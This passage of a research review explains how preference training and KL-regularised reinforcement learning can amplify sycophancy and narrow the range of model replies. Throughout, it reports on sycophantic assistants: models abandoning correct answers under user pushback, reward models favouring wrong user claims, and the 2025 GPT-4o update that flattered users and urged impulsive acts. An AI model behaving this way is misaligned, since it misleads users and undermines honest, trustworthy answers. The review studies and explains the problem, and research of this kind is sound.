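Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If raters choose the agreeing reply in 73% of comparisons, its score should end up about 1 point above the other reply's.

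A chat model left to chase the score alone could drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new, old)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the replies the new model writes. It is 0 when the probabilities have not changed. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, so the reward changes it less.

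The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

To see why, call this solution π\*, and let Z be the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1. The reward of any reply then equals β ln(π\*/old) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the aim turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(new, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and is 0 only when the new model equals π\*, so no model can do better than π\*. Real training only approximates π\*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model, is designed to reach the same solution.

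### How a small lean grows

Suppose a model agrees with users 60% of the time, agreeing replies score 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of agreeing start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which gives 11.1. The model now agrees about 92% of the time, although raters preferred agreement in only 73% of comparisons.

A much weaker preference for agreement can have the same effect if β is smaller. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, its score is only 0.2 higher, but with β at 0.1 the model again agrees 92% of the time. If agreeing replies instead score 1 point lower and β is 0.5, agreement falls from 60% to 17%.

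Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when preference training makes a model endorse more false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their β is the inverse of the one here.) The result depends on how often the model agreed before training. In the first example, a model that initially agreed with a particular false claim 1% of the time would agree with it only 7% of the time after training, so there is little agreement to amplify in a model that is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks.

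The average reward doesn't always determine whether training raises or lowers agreement, and light and heavy training on the same reward model can have opposite effects. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing replies then average only 0.2. Light training, with β at 2, lowers agreement slightly, from 60% to 58%. Heavier training, with β at 0.5, raises it from 60% to 78%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few charming replies.

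### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that chat assistants tell users what they want to hear. The researchers tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

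To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

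Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred, though not always the top one. Raters also preferred truthful replies. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was at most about as strong as in the 55% example.

In another experiment, the researchers compared pairs of replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without reasons 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a preference for detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder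 misconceptions. To make the test difficult, the researchers didn't let raters look anything up and used the agreeing reply that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found no general preference for flattery among raters. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o write a plain and a flattering version of each answer. Raters chose the flattering version about half the time. Four reward models chose it at a similar rate, but disagreed with the majority of raters on about 41% of pairs.

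When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, much more often than human raters did. Developers now often use models to supply some of the comparisons for preference training. A chat model trained on these judgments could learn to flatter more than one trained on human judgments.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched 2,500 training examples for the source of reward-model biases. When only one of two replies used a list, raters had chosen that reply 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. These imbalances could teach a reward model to favour lists and jargon, but the researchers don't report a similar imbalance for flattery.

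### What reward models prefer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions.

The 63% comes from an older model based on DeBERTa and is hard to interpret, because the model's rankings may be unstable. When the user suggested the right answer, the model favoured it only 60% of the time, even though it had ranked the same answer first without any suggestion. The pattern is clearer for a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when that answer was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong.

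The researchers tried to remove sycophancy by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. This worked fairly well for biases such as the one against expressed uncertainty, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. Agreeing with a user who is right is often the best reply, so a reward model can't simply penalize agreement.

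Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took a set of factual questions that each contained a user's mistake, had a model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

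So reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most of these prompts. Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts, how much the scores differ and how often the model already agreed. In the same experiments, a model with preference training was more sycophantic overall than the version without it. Using the Claude 2 reward model, Sharma and colleagues found that selecting the best of up to 32 replies made two kinds of sycophancy less common, but reinforcement learning made some kinds more common.

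### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy,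 because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI used user approval both in training the update and in deciding whether to launch it, so a model that pleased users too much could pass the tests before launch. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

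This is the clearest case in which training on approval appears to have made a widely used assistant more sycophantic. It wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and the company described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account also suggests that the effect depends on which reward signal is used, because the main one had apparently been limiting sycophancy.

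### Agreement before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training. They used three tests:

- **Rebuttals:** the share of correct answers to maths and medical questions that a model gives up when a user argues for a wrong one
- **Opinions:** how often a model sides with a user who has described their background and beliefs, where 50% would be neutral
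- **Social sycophancy:** how often a model protects a user's self-image, by validating their feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a questionable premise

The last test, ELEPHANT, comes from Cheng and colleagues. Some of its prompts are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The test uses only forum posts where other members decided that the poster had. Comforting these posters isn't always a mistake, so changes in the scores between stages are more informative than the scores themselves.

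| Test | Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
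| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change was only about 0.3 percentage points, while social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of instruction tuning. OLMo 3's opinion score also rose by 11.7 points after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, when no rater was choosing the agreeable reply.

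The pretrained models already sided with users on about 72% of the opinion questions. Text prediction can explain this better than agreement in general. If a document opens with someone describing their conservative beliefs and then asking a political question, a conservative answer is a likely continuation. A bare claim such as "Homework is a waste of time" makes it much harder to predict who will speak next.

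Despite these results, preference training may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three models' training data, the replies that raters or judges chose were, on average, closer to a sycophantic pattern of internal activity than the ones they rejected. Much of the instruction-tuning data also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so a small model could learn agreeable habits by imitating them before its own preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

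### Accepting a claim and backing down

Studies disagree about where in training sycophancy starts, partly because they measure different behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish accepting a claim included in the question from giving up an answer after the user objects. They tested 13 versions of models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions.

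In all the pretrained models, opening the question with a claim such as "I think the answer is B" made B more likely. Chat-tuned models switched to the suggested answer less often than pretrained ones, but the suggestion may still have influenced them as much or more. A model switches only when the suggestion's effect is greater than the original answer's lead over the suggested one. For example, it switches if the lead is 1 and the effect is 2. If chat training raises the lead to 5 and the effect to 3, the model no longer switches, even though the suggestion has more influence.

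After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every chat-tuned version abandoned more of theirs. Even among the fifth of answers they had held most firmly, the finished chat models abandoned between 6% and 52%. This tendency to back down was present after instruction tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

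Pretrained models often backed down in response to the rebuttals in the table. This seems to conflict with the result above, but those rebuttals argued for a different answer, sometimes with reasons and citations, whereas "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest one. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, pretrained Llama 3.1 switched about half the time, close to the 59% for Tülu 3's pretrained version, which is the same Llama model.

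Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints (saved versions) from 30 open model lineages. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, so every checkpoint had the same position to defend. In one story, a person bakes peanuts into a friend's cookies "because he is deathly allergic to nuts". When the user gave an opposing opinion, the chance that a model called Hermes 3 would drop its assigned verdict on this act rose from 12% to 94%.

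In most lineages, models gave in to opposing opinions before any post-training. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a switch by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Soon after the developers added instruction data to pretraining, the difference was 59 points. A model described as "pretrained" may therefore already have seen examples of assistant behavior. Across lineages, the difference typically rose or fell by 11 points between pretraining and release.

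Later training influenced which questions a model gave way on more than pretraining did. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the released Tülu 3 8B would give way on under pressure, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding the checkpoint from after preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding a model trained differently from the same pretrained one removed only 19%. That checkpoint should predict well, since it is one training stage from the released model. But the result shows that two models can have the same average sycophancy and give way on quite different questions.

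These stage-by-stage results all come from open models, most of them small, and few of the tests involve long conversations. Developers of commercial assistants may use stronger preference training and signals that open models lack, such as ratings from millions of users. The GPT-4o case suggests that such signals can matter more than one would expect from the averages in the table.

### Asking less and arguing more

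Besides agreeing too readily, a model can skip the work of reaching an understanding by asking too few questions. Shaikh's group found that GPT-3.5 asked far fewer follow-up questions than human supporters did, and that during preference training Mistral 7B became worse at choosing when to ask. Raters who judge one reply at a time may have encouraged this, because a question delays the answer and its benefit usually comes a turn later, after the rater has already chosen.

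But models don't always avoid conflict. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents argue over a refund, a bad review and an apology in a dispute about a sports jersey that a buyer had ordered for a sick nephew. They ran 250 disputes each with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared them with 248 disputes between people playing the same roles. The agents were given personalities and priorities similar to those of the human players.

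All four models expressed more anger than people did, according to an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.286 for people, about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.65 for Claude. Gemini agents walked away from 53% of their disputes, and Claude agents from almost none. Claude nevertheless came closest to people in its mix of bargaining strategies, such as appealing to shared interests, rights or power.

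A model that readily agrees as an assistant can therefore argue when its role calls for it. This fits the idea that training shapes how an assistant treats its user without making the model unable to disagree in general. But the researchers wrote the conflict into the instructions, so the disputes don't show how the models would respond if a user started an argument.

### Whether agreeing and echoing share a cause

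Agreeing and echoing often occur together, as in the telephone calls where GPT-4 began a quarter of its turns with "absolutely". But a correction can echo the user as closely as agreement does, so rewarding agreement doesn't necessarily increase repetition.

Copying from context is a better candidate for a shared cause. Yao and colleagues tested the sentence "One of the listed options is B," which mentions an answer without endorsing it. It had between half and all of the effect of saying that a professor specialising in the topic had chosen B, and a third to three quarters of the effect of a user insisting on B. Much of what looks like deference may therefore come from the extra mention, which would make B more likely just as earlier words make their own repetition more likely.

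The effects of chat training suggest that reusing a partner's grammar and backing down have separate causes. In the DailyDialog replies, chat-tuned models were less prone to reuse their partner's grammar than pretrained ones, once the amount of grammar in the replies was held constant. In Yao's tests, chat-tuned models backed down more. If both behaviors had the same cause, chat training should have changed them in the same direction. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

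Preference training could also increase echoing by making replies longer, even without rewarding agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models scored a padded version of an answer higher than a shorter one 60% of the time. This effect may vary between assistants, since Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long answers instead.

Kwon and colleagues measured how closely the two sides matched each other's language, as well as how their disputes ended. The human score for matching was 0.311, and the models' averages differed from it by 0.004 to 0.014. The published gaps don't show whether the models matched more or less than people. Claude and Gemini were both within 5% of the human score, although one almost never walked away and the other walked away from half its disputes. This suggests that language matching and walking away can vary separately,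 but four models are too few to establish it.

None of these studies changed how much a model agrees and then measured how much it echoes, so the idea that agreement and echoing have a common cause remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving two copies of a model the same preference training, but penalising agreement in only one. They could then compare both copies' replies with human replies to the same turns, at equal length. If the penalised copy agreed less but echoed just as much, rewarding agreement would not be the cause of the echoing.

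## How preference training narrows the range of replies

Preference training can make a model's replies less varied as well as more agreeable. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a model mostly gives a few likely answers although many others would be acceptable. Raters' preference for familiar text could cause this, but the training objective can also cause it without that bias. Other training stages can narrow replies more. In one version of the open model OLMo 3, instruction tuning on text from just two other models removed far more variety than preference training did.

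### A preference for familiar text

Suppose 50% of a pretrained model's metaphors for time compare it to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver. If the three are equally good and receive equal rewards, preference training should leave these shares unchanged. Its optimal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β), which is the same for all three because β is a constant that sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the pretrained model.

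Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't score equally good replies equally. They call the tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text *typicality bias*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To model the bias, Zhang and colleagues add a term to the reward:

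reward = true quality + α × ln(old probability)

The old probability stands in for familiarity, because a pretrained model gives high probability to the kind of text it has seen often. α is the strength of the bias. Since exp((α/β) × ln(old probability)) is the old probability raised to the power α/β, the best solution becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

The three metaphors are equally good, so only the first factor matters. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by that total gives the river about 78% of the replies, the thief 17% and the weaver 5%. The entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.93 bits, and the effective number of metaphors falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

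If the pretrained model used each metaphor in a third of its replies, cubing would change nothing. The bias also matters little when one reply is clearly better than the rest. It works as a tie-breaker, so it should do the most harm in jokes, stories and small talk, where many replies are about equally good. In one of Zhang's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one every time, about a car that gets a flat tyre from a fork in the road.

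### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply's correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate how probable each reply was. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model and found that raters tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful, with α at 0.57 for Llama and 0.65 for GLM (both p < 10⁻¹⁴). When the gap in probability was one standard deviation, the more probable reply had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

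Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a sound preference for better replies.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five pretrained models. The models assigned the preferred reply a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, where 50% would mean no bias. This check didn't control for correctness, and the judgments in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

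The estimates of α are also hard to convert into an amount of narrowing. In the formula, α multiplies the log probability of the whole reply, but in the HelpSteer analysis it multiplies the average log probability per token, which is 100 times smaller for a 100-token reply. For replies of that length, an α of 0.57 gives an exponent of 1 + 0.57/(100β). If β is 0.1, the exponent is only 1.06, which would change shares of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 51%, 30% and 19%. If β is 0.001, the exponent is 6.7, and the most common reply's share would rise to 97%. There is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but how much this narrows a model's replies depends heavily on β.

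### Narrowing without biased raters

Maximising the average reward without a penalty would put all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse. The KL penalty counteracts this but may not keep much variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by comparing any two replies under the best solution:

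ln(new₁/new₂) = ln(old₁/old₂) + (reward₁ − reward₂)/β

Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the higher-scoring reply ends up e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 10⁴³ times. After perfect training, the model would almost never give the lower-scoring reply. This can happen without a preference for familiar text, because reward models rarely give two different replies exactly the same score. Even random errors in the scores could decide which reply the model gives.

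Giving all good replies the same score avoids this problem, but then training can't make a rare good reply as likely as a common one. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 57% of attempts, by a rare method in 3%, and gets it wrong in the other 40%. If training removes all the wrong answers, the common method accounts for 95% of attempts and the rare one for 5%. The ratio between them is still 19 to 1, whatever the value of β.

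When a rare reply scores higher than a common one, β determines which the model gives more often after training. In one of GX-Chen's examples, a reply with a score of 0.75 is 6.7 times as likely before training as a reply with a score of 1. Training makes the higher-scoring reply the more likely one only if β is below about 0.13. The model gives both with similar frequency only when β is near that value, and another pair of replies would need a different β.

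*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every reply the old model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is compatible with GX-Chen's result, even though the conclusions seem opposed, because a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which no user would ever see, still has a probability above zero.

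Another explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the model's own replies, so it penalises the model for giving replies that are unlikely under the target distribution, but hardly at all for leaving out likely ones. Forward KL averages over the target's replies, so it heavily penalises leaving out a likely one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that instruction tuning minimises forward KL while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing in reinforcement learning to this difference.

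GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction of the KL divergence matters less than people assume. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce a target with two peaks, and completely minimising either divergence would make it do so. If the model could only produce one bell curve, reverse KL would pick a single peak, while forward KL would spread the curve over both. On this view, replies become narrow because the reward, β and the old model usually define a target with one dominant peak. The direction could still matter in practice, since real training stops before it reaches the best solution.

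### When a small majority becomes nearly unanimous

The same mathematics can keep a minority's preferences out of a model's replies. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a prompt with two possible replies, where 51% of raters prefer one and 49% the other. A reward model that perfectly captures this split scores the first reply ln(51/49), or 0.04, above the second. Suppose the language model gave each reply half the time before training. The table shows how often it would give the majority's choice afterwards.

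| β | Share of replies that match the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. Other researchers had blamed skewed opinions on using a single reward model for people with different tastes, or on too little data. In the case Xiao and colleagues describe, the reward model is perfect, so better data wouldn't help.

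Even with β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split only if it was neutral before training. Training multiplies the model's original odds by the raters' odds. If 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges and the model already chose apples 79% of the time, it will choose apples 90% of the time after training.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the penalty was responsible by replacing it with one that rewards variety directly and doesn't refer to the old model. In theory, this makes the model's replies match the raters' preferences exactly, but OPT 1.3B, a small open model, stopped writing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is, was 2,344, compared with 7 under the standard penalty. When the researchers applied the new penalty only to replies that resembled natural language, the mismatch between the model and the reward model fell by 41% for OPT 1.3B and 29% for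 Llama 2 7B. The standard penalty therefore distorts preferences, but its pull towards the old model also keeps the text coherent.

Matching the proportions of raters' views isn't always desirable. If 30% of raters believe a false claim, a good assistant shouldn't repeat it 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts with no single correct answer, where the reply depends on opinion or taste.

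### Which stage narrows replies

Studies that compare training stages disagree about where models lose variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on human preferences made summaries less varied, both for the same input and across different inputs. But according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction-following tasks. West and Potts (2025) found that pretrained models produce more diverse output than their aligned counterparts. Their comparison covers all the training after pretraining, so it can't show which stage reduced the diversity.

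According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a 2026 study by Liu examined the training stages separately and found that instruction tuning preserved diversity, while DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. After DPO, a model's answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and most of its questions have a right answer, so giving the same answer every time would be an improvement only if that answer were true.

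Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a different pattern in OLMo 3 7B. They followed three versions:

- **Think:** Instruction tuning used about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed.
- **Instruct:** This version started from Think's instruction-tuned copy. It had further instruction tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, then DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
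- **RL-Zero:** Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began straight after pretraining.

Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, which included summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions. The researchers removed Think's written-out reasoning and scored only the final answers. The table gives the variety of meaning (1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers) as a percentage of the pretrained model's score.

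| Version | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in instruction tuning. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 also gained most of its social sycophancy at that stage. Instruct started at Think's 38%, and its second round of instruction tuning restored variety, raising the figure to 62%. DPO then removed 37% of Instruct's remaining variety, but only 11% of Think's.

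Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had less effect on Think than on Instruct because Think's replies were already so alike. When the preferred and rejected replies in a pair both resemble what the model usually writes, the training signal is weak. But the two models' preference data also differed. Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models' starting points.

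These results can explain why earlier studies traced the loss of diversity to different training stages. Most of the loss comes before preference training if the instruction data are narrow, while broader data leave more variety for preference training to remove. However, the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and its two versions aren't independent because Instruct inherited part of its training from Think.

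Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks narrowed OLMo 3 less than the theory might suggest. Although the training used no KL penalty, RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety and Think became slightly more varied. The formulas describe where training would eventually lead, and real training may stop long before that. Versions of RL-Zero rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of their variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. The only steep fall was in Instruct on the school maths problems of GSM8K, where reinforcement learning removed variety equal to 37% of the pretrained model's score.

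Replies narrowed more in meaning than in wording. In Think's stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between pretraining and the end of training, while the measure for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Narrow examples, narrow replies

If nearly all the metaphors in the instruction-tuning examples compare time to a river, a well-trained model will do the same. Forward KL favours covering the whole range of the training examples, but that range may be much narrower than what people would write. The two models that supplied Think's examples had also been through their own later training, so the range of their replies may already have been narrow.

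One open model kept writing stories that involved a lighthouse and a character called Elias. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning narrows replies even when its examples are varied. They compared the model with the data it should imitate by measuring each one's collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. The *collision ratio* is the model's probability divided by the data's. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too narrow (mode collapse), and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied (over-dispersion).

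Errors in a fitted model can make its answers too narrow or too varied. Suppose the right shares for three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%. The probability that two answers match, called the collision probability, is then 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If half of all training runs produce shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other half produce 40%, 30% and 30%, the average shares are right, but the collision probabilities are 0.46 and 0.34. These average 0.40, so the models are slightly too narrow on average. A model that has learned nothing and picks each answer a third of the time has a collision probability of 0.33, so it is too varied.

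The researchers trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started with random parameters were too varied after the smallest amounts of training data, but slightly too narrow at most larger amounts. Models that initially favoured a few common tokens were too narrow. In both cases, the gap between the models and the true probabilities shrank with enough data.

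They then tested four chat-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 2B and Qwen3.5 4B, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the researchers compared the model's answers with those of at least 60 real people from that group. For three of the models, the median collision ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers had roughly one to two thirds of the variety of the human answers. The ratio for Qwen3.5 2B was close to 1.

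Training on real people's answers corrected this. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio on every survey was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it came back down. In coding tasks, the Gemma models' programs initially varied too little compared with human programmers' work, and the Qwen models' programs varied too much. Training on human programs moved all four models' ratios closer to 1.

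So instruction tuning doesn't have to narrow a model if it uses enough examples from the population the model should represent. The experiment doesn't show how these chat-tuned models became narrow, and choosing a survey answer is much simpler than holding a conversation. The result also doesn't extend to preference training. Instruction tuning approaches the distribution of its examples as their number grows, but the solution that preference training approaches can be too narrow even with unlimited comparisons, as with the 51% to 49% split.

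### The effect of chat templates

A chat model receives each conversation inside a template, with special markers that show where every speaker's turn begins and ends. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make replies to open-ended prompts more alike. This could be because later training teaches the model to write like an assistant whenever the markers appear. If so, the same model may still be able to write more varied text without them.

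The similarity persisted when Yun and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random. This is some evidence that typicality bias isn't the only cause. Raising probabilities to the power 3 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 3, so a higher temperature should undo that effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because temperature acts on one token at a time, while the formula applies to whole replies.

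Karouzos and colleagues tested another part of the format, the reasoning that Think writes before it answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer directly. Accuracy fell on all six sets of tasks with checkable answers, but variety increased only slightly, and only for stories and instruction following. They conclude that the narrowing comes from what the model has learned, not from the format of its output. Their test supports this for written-out reasoning, but they kept the rest of the template, so their findings don't contradict Yun's result.

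### Lost variety and lost errors

Some of the variety that training removes isn't worth keeping. Suppose a pretrained model answers a maths problem 16 times, getting it right eight times by the same method and making eight different mistakes. If it uses the right method all 16 times after training, its answers are far less varied, but it has lost only its errors. Karouzos and colleagues associate this defence of later training with Lake and colleagues (2025).

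Variety was measured among all answers and then among only the correct ones, to separate the loss caused by removing errors from any other loss. If variety falls just as much among correct answers, removing errors can't explain the fall. The table shows how much of the total fall remained among correct answers.

| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
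| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

By this measure, most of the variety lost in code came from the loss of incorrect answers, while most of the variety lost in maths and instruction following did not. The result for code is less certain than it looks, because similarity of meaning may miss differences in how programs work. When the researchers compared program structure, they found that Think's correct programs were much more alike than the pretrained model's. But the figures they quote come from different benchmarks, HumanEval for Think and MBPP for the pretrained model, so the size of the difference is unclear.

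The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero and the version of Think without written-out reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for this version of Think. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test.

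Advice, stories and opinions have no list of correct answers, so it is much harder to tell whether training has removed variety or just errors. One option is to compare only high-quality replies. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) did this and found that preference-tuned models were more diverse among their high-quality outputs. A pretrained model's replies can differ simply because many ramble or ignore the request, and a quality filter removes those.

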